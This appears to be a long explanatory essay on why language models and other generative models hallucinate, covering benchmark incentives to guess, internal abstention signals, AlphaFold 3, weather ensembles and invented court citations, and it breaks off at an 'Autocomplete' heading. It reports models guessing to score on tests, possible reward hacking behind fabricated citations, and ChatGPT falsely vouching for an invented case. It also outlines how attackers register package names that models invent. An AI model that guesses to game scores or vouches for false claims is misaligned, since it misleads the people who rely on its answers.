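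Besides getting rare facts wrong, models can make errors on tasks that follow simple rules, such as counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The word's tokens might be D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and found the single D.

Invented references are harder to explain. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so Kalai and colleagues expect few titles to be singletons. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If they are right, the singleton bound does not account for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

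### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to limit this training, because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever *q* is above zero.

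Models have an incentive to guess when a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Asked for 3,650 birthdays it has no information about, a model that always guesses would score about ten points and state about 3,640 false dates, while a model that always abstains would score zero. Web search does not remove this incentive, because a guess can still raise the score when the search finds nothing. A penalty for wrong answers removes it when a guess is too unlikely to be right to justify the risk.

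They checked ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as these stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH
- BBH and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which tests software repairs
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions

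In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Abstaining could therefore score lower than giving a partly false answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests treat uncertainty differently. One of the four leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Anthropic has also reported a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

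Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much accuracy can hide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had earlier published somewhat different figures for a similar pair of models, but the accuracy ranking was the same and the gap in errors was similarly large. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

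### Testing the assumptions

The whole argument rests on four assumptions:

1. The training data contain no errors.
2. Pretraining produces a calibrated model.
3. Some facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the data helps to predict them.
4. Benchmark scoring affects how developers train and choose their models.

Real training data contain errors. Kalai and colleagues assume perfect data to show that models would hallucinate even then, and errors in the data should only add to the problem. They also assume that the training data consist of questions and answers like those the model will later face. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect models to make more errors when it doesn't hold. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

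The evidence for calibration is fairly good. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose approximately linearly with the singleton rate. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which is consistent with the formula.

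Some facts are more arbitrary than others. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but a chemist can often tell which untested compounds are plausible. An earlier version of the singleton bound, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under that assumption, a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything.

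They instead consider a set of unseen claims that the data make plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. When a model generates claims from this set, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The model should therefore produce, on average, one true claim for every false one if each claim has a 50% chance of being true, and one for every four false ones if the chance is 20%.

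Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different singleton rates. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer that became available only after the model's training data ended. More singletons led to more discoveries in both model families they tested. In fields with this much structure, a high singleton rate therefore produces useful predictions as well as errors.

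The claim that benchmarks lead developers to train models to guess has the least support. The survey shows that guessing raises test scores, but not that any company trained a model to guess for that reason. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini, which abstains far more than o4-mini and scores lower on SimpleQA accuracy, so in that case the incentive did not lead to more guessing. Developers may also encourage guessing in other ways. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

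Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the effect of post-training more directly by putting 900 questions on law, medicine and other sciences to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. On the questions that asked for obscure but real publications, the estimated chance of at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers.

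The prompt also affected how often models fabricated citations. Post-trained models did so in 34% of answers to a neutral prompt and in 74% when the prompt asked for citations. Asking only for a longer answer raised the rate much less. In the first three base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to 1%, but in a fourth, added later, it raised the rate.

These results show that post-training can make one kind of hallucination much more common, at least in open models of moderate size, but not that rewards are the reason. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure publications, where the incentive to invent citations is strongest, but it did not. Much of the pattern could be explained by models learning to supply citations on request, which would produce more citations overall, including false ones. The early rise during fine-tuning also suggests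 that the example answers matter at least as much as any later scoring.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and that of a "ground truth" function, which gives the right output for every input. They show that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate, so a model that people use for all kinds of problems must sometimes be wrong.

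Proofs of this sort rely on a diagonal argument. Given a numbered list of all possible models, someone could invent a ground truth that differs from model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else, without ever stating a falsehood. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining makes those models calibrated. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

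The two sides disagree mainly about whether abstaining counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as one whenever the ground truth contains an answer, while Kalai and colleagues always treat it as valid. Someone who might act on a false answer has good reason to prefer the second definition. But the counterexample, a program that answers only a fixed list of questions and simple sums, shows little about practical systems because it would not be much use as an assistant. Working out how often a model must abstain to avoid errors is a separate and harder problem.

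The proof by Xu and colleagues also has limited practical force. It shows that a model will fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be very rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the errors people meet in practice.

### Internal signs of not knowing

A model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal of OpenAI's account, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that current models lack any such mechanism. In their view, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only continues patterns in text. They argue that it could learn to write "I don't know" as another pattern but would have no basis for deciding when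 to do so, even with better scoring.

The "Licensing Oracle", a separate program, compares each proposed answer with a structured database and blocks any that fail the check. It reportedly prevented every false answer in tests. This shows that an external checker can work when it has the right database, but it doesn't rule out a useful signal within the model itself, which several studies have found.

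Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler components. They found components that respond to whether the model recognises a person or thing. Changing these could make a model refuse questions about something it recognised or invent details about something it didn't. They found the components in a base model, and the same components also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused a mechanism from pretraining.

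Lindsey and colleagues reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. As *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model refuses by default, and signs of a familiar name suppress the refusal. If this happens by mistake, the model answers without the knowledge it needs.

A model can register that a question has no answer and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Just before each model's first token, they took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

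The result was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. In pairs with one question of each kind, the answerable question had the higher result about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the result was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small additional program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

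That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that transformers have no basis for abstaining. However, a signal that predicts a refusal does not necessarily show that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal state predicts its behaviour better than the wording of the question does. The internal state was better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, by 7 points in one small model and 16 in another. In a third, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

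One of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, refused 147 of the 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions of that kind name a year, so the model may have been reacting to recent dates. Its internal state predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 points better than the question's wording and expected difficulty did.

Kazei also pushed the same model's internal state towards refusal. The model then began to refuse almost every time, but it completed only about a third of those refusals and went on to answer in the rest. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged. The push therefore changed how the model started its reply but not its knowledge.

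Llama 3.2 3B's internal state gave a much stronger signal of whether its answers were correct than the other two models' did. On two standard sets of factual questions, predictions based on that state beat predictions based on the question by 21 to 25 points. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a step that created refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on the other two models describe no similar step. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause, but it fits the idea that developers can train a model to make better use of information about which questions it can answer correctly.

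## When an error misleads

If a reader recognises an invented reference and deletes it, the model has made an error but misled nobody. Whether a false output misleads therefore depends on what the reader knows and on any checks made before a decision.

### Corrosive hallucinations

Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, asks how scientists can draw reliable conclusions from models that sometimes hallucinate. An April 2025 version of the paper singled out "corrosive" hallucinations as the dangerous ones. They meet three conditions:

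- The error is substantive, so it can change a conclusion. A forecast that is wrong by a hundredth of a degree usually doesn't qualify.
- The error is non-strategic, meaning that nobody introduced it on purpose. Physicists often leave friction out of a calculation to make it simpler, but they know this and allow for it.
- The error resists anticipation. The people who use the output cannot foresee it and allow for it.

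The August 2026 version defines a hallucination differently, as an output that non-strategically misrepresents its subject under the usual interpretation of such outputs, where the misrepresentation comes from the model's own generation. Errors copied from the training data or the prompt do not count, so the summary that repeated the Tarnley newspaper's "eight months" is not a hallucination under Rathkopf's definition.

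The new definition also drops the condition about anticipation. Rathkopf compares hallucinations with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. People who know about the illusion still see it, but they no longer misjudge the lines. Similarly, an output can remain a hallucination after everyone has recognised it as one.

Rathkopf illustrates the role of interpretation with a website of artificial cat pictures, made by a network trained on photographs of real cats. Suppose someone is learning about cats from a mixture of these pictures and real photographs. People normally take a photograph to show a particular animal at a particular time and place. By that standard the generated pictures misrepresent, because the cats in them never existed. But if the learner knows which pictures came from the network, those pictures are still good evidence of what cats generally look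 like. If an animal shelter used one of the generated pictures in an advertisement, it would mislead anyone who hoped to adopt that cat.

### Outputs that fall between the training examples

A rival definition compares outputs with data instead of asking what they represent. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define the set of hallucinations as

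*H*(*q*) = {*x* : *q*(*x*) < ε}

where *q*(*x*) is the probability density of an output *x* in the real data and ε is zero or a vanishingly small number. A hallucination is thus something that practically never occurs in the real distribution. The April 2025 version of Rathkopf's paper described this as a definition based on the distribution that the model has learned, which is a mistake that the 2026 version corrects. The difference matters because a model can learn to give a six-fingered hand a fairly high probability.

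Aithal and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers in three tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The number 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest clusters, so it essentially never occurs in such data. But when they drew 100 million samples from the model, some fell between clusters. They call this mode interpolation (a mode is a region where data are concentrated). More training data made these samples rarer, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made samples between it and the second cluster much rarer. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

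The cause lies in how a diffusion model removes noise. At each step the model estimates the score function, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, which points toward more probable data. Between two clusters the true slope changes abruptly, so a sample slightly to either side of the midpoint should move toward the nearer cluster. A neural network learns a smoother version, which leaves some samples in the middle. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with the true score function, these samples disappeared.

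Their next dataset consisted of black-and-white images with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of 50%. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. The model was interpolating in its internal representation, not between the pixels of two images. The team also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it produced hands with missing fingers or with six to eight. These errors can't be due to hands being small or partly hidden in the training pictures, which is a common explanation for bad hands.

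At each denoising step, the model also predicts the finished picture. Aithal and colleagues found that this prediction settled late in the process for good samples but kept changing for hallucinated ones. They therefore measured the prediction's variance over a range of steps and discarded samples whose variance exceeded a threshold.

| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
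| Three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hands result comes from about 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves, 40 with the wrong number of fingers and 88 with five. At the reported rates, the filter removes 32 of the bad hands and about 17 of the good ones. This lowers the share of bad hands from 31% to about 10%, which is still too high for a medical textbook.

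Unfiltered errors can also affect later models. When the researchers repeatedly trained a new model on the previous one's output, hallucinated shapes quickly became more common. By the twentieth generation, the grid of 25 clusters had almost collapsed into a single cluster. Filtering each generation's output before training the next model slowed the decline.

Rathkopf objects that such a filter is too conservative for science. A sample between known clusters may be an error or a discovery, and a researcher who discards everything unusual will discard the discoveries along with the errors. Science aims to understand the phenomenon, and a dataset is only evidence about it, shaped by what people chose to measure and how.

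This objection is stronger against the filter than against the definition. If *q* covered everything that exists in nature, a real but undiscovered protein shape would have some probability and would not be a hallucination. In practice, *q* describes the population the dataset came from, which may leave out kinds of protein that are hard to study. The filter doesn't calculate *q*, which is unknown outside toy examples. It measures only how unstable the prediction was. Predictions of real discoveries might be as unstable as those of six-fingered hands, but none of the four datasets contained a discovery that could test this.

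### AlphaFold 3

Rathkopf's main example of managed error is AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Most parts of a protein fold into a stable shape, but some, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no fixed shape. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) warn in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the model may invent plausible structure in these regions. A chemist who relied on such a prediction could design a drug to fit a structure that does not exist.

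The previous version, AlphaFold 2, produced a single best estimate. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, so it can draw a sharp, detailed structure even where it is uncertain about the positions of the atoms. The developers added three main safeguards:

1. They added structures predicted by an earlier system, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. That system usually draws disordered regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate them. Abramson and colleagues report that this greatly reduced hallucination.
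2. The program normally generates 25 candidates and ranks them. The ranking penalises overlapping atoms and favours structures that leave more of the protein's surface exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions tend to do.
3. Each atom in the chosen structure receives a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. Scientists can then rely on one part of a structure and disregard another.

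The April 2025 version of Rathkopf's paper got two of the details wrong. It said AlphaFold 3 used violation losses, which are training penalties for chemically impossible structures, but those were part of AlphaFold 2. Abramson and colleagues explain that diffusion training made them unnecessary, because a model that learns to remove small amounts of noise also learns how neighbouring atoms fit together.

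The 2025 version also wrongly described pLDDT as reflecting agreement among the model's samples. A separate part of the network, the confidence head, computes pLDDT. During training, the program generates a complete structure and compares it with the experimental one, and the confidence head learns to predict the errors. The 2026 version describes this correctly and no longer mentions violation losses.

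A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when certain molecules are. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, and all ten samples for the unbound protein were closed. Anyone who judged the unbound prediction by whether the samples agreed would have trusted it.

Rathkopf argues that the ranking works because it selects more accurate structures as the number of candidates grows. But Abramson and colleagues saw large gains from generating many more candidates for antibodies bound to their targets, and not in general for other kinds of molecule.

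Some errors also get past all the safeguards. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on a benchmark of proteins with small molecules, even though the ranking penalised such errors. Hallucinated regions typically, but not always, receive very low confidence scores. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that confidence scores failed under deliberately chosen mutations, and raises concerns for protein design, where people use such predictions to select new proteins.

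The remaining errors may be hard to see partly because of how generative models learn. Rathkopf suggests that the models learn local patterns better than long-range ones, so their output can look right in every detail and still be wrong as a whole. AlphaFold 3's training fits this description. Its accuracy within single chains reached 97% of its maximum after 20,000 training steps, while its accuracy where two proteins meet took 60,000 steps to reach the same level.

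### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have dealt with unreliable individual predictions for decades. Small errors in measurements of today's weather grow quickly, so weather services run an ensemble of many forecasts, each from slightly different starting conditions. Each forecast shows one way the weather could develop. If 30 of 100 show rain on Friday, the forecaster can start from 30% when estimating the chance of rain, though that figure is not yet a reliable probability.

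The 2025 version of Rathkopf's paper used GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model for weather, as its second case. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, generates the state 12 hours later, and repeats this until the forecast covers 15 days. Different random noise produces a different forecast.

According to the 2025 version, GenCast's training included a penalty for breaking physical laws. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes no such penalty. The training objective is the squared difference between predicted and actual values, weighted by variable, altitude, grid cell area and noise level. GenCast therefore has to learn physically plausible weather from its 40 years of training data.

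The protection comes mainly from the ensemble and from testing it against real weather. GenCast's predicted tracks for Typhoon Hagibis were spread over a wide area a week before it reached Japan in October 2019, but were close together by the day before. A reader who saw only one of the early tracks could easily have prepared the wrong stretch of coast. Seeing all of them would have shown that the landing place was still uncertain.

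Price and colleagues checked whether the spread of GenCast's ensembles matched the size of their errors. The ideal ratio of spread to error is 1, and GenCast's was usually very close but slightly below, so it was slightly overconfident. In tests on the weather of 2019, its 50-member ensembles beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. GenCast has since become a standard benchmark for newer models, including FGN in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

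The 2026 version of Rathkopf's paper replaces GenCast with SEEDS, a Google system that generates many forecasts from a few physics-based ones. In *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*, Li, Carver and colleagues (2024) usually generated 512 forecasts from two. They also examined a July 2022 heatwave in Lisbon. None of the 31 forecasts that the American physics-based ensemble made seven days earlier reached the actual temperature. SEEDS generated 16,384 possible states from two of those forecasts, and the range of these states covered the event much better. The generated heatwaves went beyond anything in the two starting forecasts, and they were useful because they represented a real danger.

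Rathkopf treats a single ensemble member as false if it is physically impossible, because a member is not a claim that a particular future will happen. The pressure at different heights, for example, depends on the temperature of the air between them, because warm air weighs less than cold air of the same volume. A generated state could contain temperatures and pressures that are each plausible but cannot occur together. Li and colleagues checked that the generated maps had realistic spatial patterns and relations between variables, but Rathkopf notes that they could not rule out such errors in individual members.

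One impossible member in an ensemble of 512 can change an estimated probability by at most 0.2 percentage points, but 50 members with the same fault could change it by almost 10. An ensemble therefore protects its users only as long as hallucinations are uncommon and do not all shift the estimate in the same direction. It does not protect someone who treats a single member as the forecast.

### Predicting where a world model will fail

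*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that hallucinations can be anticipated. A world model predicts what a camera would show after an action, such as a robot moving its arm. Planning software can try out actions in the model before choosing one, so a false prediction can lead to a bad action before anyone sees the prediction.

They trained a model with 350 million parameters on videos of 200 simulated tasks, from arcade games to robot control, and kept ten more tasks for testing. They found three kinds of failure:

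- The model misreads the scene before predicting anything. For instance, it may replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from its training data.
- It ignores the action and shows the same plausible future whatever the player does.
- Its prediction departs from the rules of the scene, as when a ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures to situations that are rare in the training data. To predict the failures, they used three signals that don't require a correct answer for comparison. The first is how much the predicted frame changes when it is converted into a picture and back. The second is how much the prediction still changes in the later denoising steps, similar to what Aithal and colleagues measured with pictures. The third is how far apart several predictions are when generated from different random noise.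 Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divided each one by the amount of motion.

Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality on 9,000 video sequences the model had not seen. This is strong evidence that the model's errors follow a pattern. However, the quality measure compares pixels, so it does not distinguish a convincing falsehood from a merely blurred prediction.

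The researchers also used the signals to choose which new data to collect. On the ten unfamiliar tasks, software that planned with the existing model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions. Training the model further on 50 recordings per task, chosen because the model was likely to fail on them, raised the score to 0.325. Recordings of experts or of people playing raised it to 0.362. Recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228, so more data helped only when it covered useful situations.

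These scores come from three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance. "Preventable" is also too strong a word for an improvement of this size. The experiments do show that people can sometimes predict where hallucinations are likely. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that they do not know whether the same holds for much larger models or for real robots.

### Invented court cases

Text is a harder test of the 2025 definition, because users are often in a hurry and working outside any scientific workflow. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a cited case was real, and ChatGPT had said it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

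The error was clearly substantive, since a court may decide a case based on earlier decisions, and it was not strategic. The excuse that nobody could have anticipated it is much weaker now than it was in early 2023. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about hallucinated material in court filings, and by the end of 2025 it listed more than 500 cases. Lawyers now know that chatbots invent citations, and they can check any citation in a legal database within minutes, but some still file invented ones.

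Invented references in research papers can also be hard to recognise, according to Longreads' account of an analysis by *Nature* and the screening company Grounded AI. The title may fit the named author's field, the co-authors may really have worked together, and the volume and page numbers may match the journal and date. Because an invented reference can look right, the reliable check is to find the article itself.

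### Package names that attackers can register

Programmers install packages, which are collections of ready-made code, by typing a name that a public registry matches to a download. In the 2025 study *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 language models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. At least 5.2% of the packages named by the commercial models and 21.7% of those named by the open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in total. Newer models may make this error less often, so how the names recur is more important than the percentages.

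An invented package name is normally only a nuisance, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else. But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask a popular model for code, note which packages it invents, and publish harmful software under one of those names. If the model then suggests the same name to another programmer, the harmful software installs without an error.

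This attack works best if the model invents the same name repeatedly, because other programmers are then likely to receive it too. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each one ten more times. The invented package reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognition software can also hallucinate. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, examined transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper made of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these hallucinations potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. In one transcript, Whisper added a killing to what the speaker had said about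 a boy and an umbrella.

The errors were more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia, so software could flag such recordings for review. That would reduce the risk, but someone would still have to check the transcript against the audio, which its reader may not have. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that one medical transcription product built on Whisper deleted the original recordings. A doctor who reads those notes later cannot check them against the audio and may not remember the exact words.

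### Whether a misleading error has to be unforeseeable

The package names meet the first two conditions for a corrosive hallucination, but whether they meet the third depends on who has to be able to foresee the error. A researcher with access to the model can anticipate many of the names, and so can an attacker, but the programmer who installs the package usually can't. If an error isn't corrosive when anyone at all could foresee it, then the most dangerous names aren't corrosive, which is the wrong result.

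A defender of the condition could say that it refers to the person who relies on the output. This settles the programmer's case but not the lawyers', because they can foresee that some citations will be false without knowing which ones. Similarly, the singleton rate gives reason to expect errors about obscure people's birthdays but does not identify which dates are wrong. Such general knowledge prevents harm only if it leads someone to check or discount the answer.

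The term "misleading error" avoids the difficulty because it depends on what people did with a false output, whether or not they could have foreseen the error. It covers the repeated package name and the careless lawyer's citations, but not a hallucinated protein region that a biologist ignores because its confidence score is low.

Knowing which errors to expect still helps people decide what to do about them. A coding tool can check every suggested package against the registry, but that check will pass a name that an attacker has already registered, so a list of older, widely used packages is safer. A law firm can require someone to open every cited case. Rathkopf makes a similar point about science, concluding that researchers can build reliable procedures only where they already know a good deal about the subject. For example, AlphaFold 3's ranking uses knowledge of how disordered proteins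 behave, and nobody could write an equivalent rule in a field without such knowledge.

Whether an error misleads is separate from how serious its consequences are, which product teams grade when they set error limits. A false date in a quiz and a false dose in a medical note can both mislead, but the false dose calls for stricter precautions.

### How often readers notice

The court database can't show how often people catch invented citations, because it contains only cases in which somebody did. Experiments give a better idea. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, published in 2024, Kabir and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They also asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with answers written by people. The programmers overlooked the false information 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answers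 35% of the time, partly because those answers were thorough and well written.

The 52% comes from an early version of ChatGPT and is weak evidence about current models. The 39% may hold for longer because it concerns readers, but it comes from only 12 people. It could also rise as models improve, because the remaining mistakes may be subtler and readers who rarely find one may stop looking.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates were generally too high. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, expressing more doubt where that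 confidence was low, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

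## When an unsupported guess is worth having

An unsupported guess can be worth having even when it is probably wrong, if someone can easily check it before acting on it. The benefit of a right guess and the harm from a wrong one determine how easy and reliable the check must be.

### A guess with and without a check

Suppose a boiler has stopped working and a language model suggests that a particular valve has failed. Nothing in the manual or the fault report supports the suggestion. Its value to the heating engineer depends on five quantities:

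- *p*, the probability that the guess is right
- *B*, the benefit of acting on a right guess
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong guess
- *c*, the cost of checking
- *d*, the share of wrong guesses that the check catches

The engineer can always ignore the guess, which counts as zero. Acting on it without a check is worth, on average,

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If the engineer tests the valve first and drops the guess when it fails the test, the average value is

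*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Suppose a model's guess that a valve needs replacing has a 10% chance of being right. A right guess saves £100 of labour, an unnecessary new valve wastes £200, and testing the guess costs £3 of the engineer's time. Replacing the valve without a test loses £170 on average (£10 of expected benefit minus £180 of expected loss). A test that catches 99% of wrong guesses cuts the expected loss to £1.80, so the guess is worth £10 − £1.80 − £3 = £5.20. The test has to catch about 96% of wrong guesses to break even. If it catches only 90%, the engineer loses £11 on average.

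The second formula assumes that the test never rejects a right guess. Real tests sometimes do, and in this example the gain disappears if the test rejects more than about half of the right guesses. The benefit also depends on what the engineer would have done without the model, so the suggestion adds nothing if the engineer was already about to test that valve.

Setting the second formula to zero gives the lowest probability at which a guess is worth checking:

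*p* > (*c* + (1 − *d*)*L*) / (*B* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

For the boiler, the minimum probability is 5/102, or about 5%. Without a test, it would have to be above 67%. With a perfect test, *L* drops out and the minimum is *c*/*B*, here 3%. This is why systems that test every guess automatically can be useful even when they generate many wrong ones.

### The correctness threshold

Often nobody will check the answer, and the model can only answer or abstain. If abstaining is worth zero, answering is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

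*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. Kalai and colleagues give one point for a right answer, so a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer sets the threshold at *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). Their 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but this is a misprint, since 0.75/0.25 is 3 and a penalty of 2 would give a threshold of 67%.

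No single confidence threshold for guessing suits every question. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any size of penalty for wrong answers, so it doesn't determine the threshold.

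On a school exam, whether a guess is worth making depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten suggests answering "John Smith" to any history question that asks for a name, since about one person in 10,000 has that name. If a right answer earns one point, the guess is worthwhile when there is no penalty, but not when a wrong answer loses more than about a ten-thousandth of a point. The embarrassment of reading the answer aloud in class is surely a bigger penalty than that.

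The rule is much older than language models. In 1970, Chow published a version for programs that sort things into classes and can decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, so the program should pick a class only when that class has a probability above 80%. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimates. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Answering would gain 0.2 points on average if the reported confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 0.6.

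Models also have confidence thresholds that nobody stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, given no instructions about a threshold, answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer did about 0.63 times as much harm as a right one did good, which is far too lenient for medicine and perhaps too strict for a pub quiz. The same model abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty for wrong answers represents only one attitude to risk, and describes a way to train one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states.

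### Autocomplete

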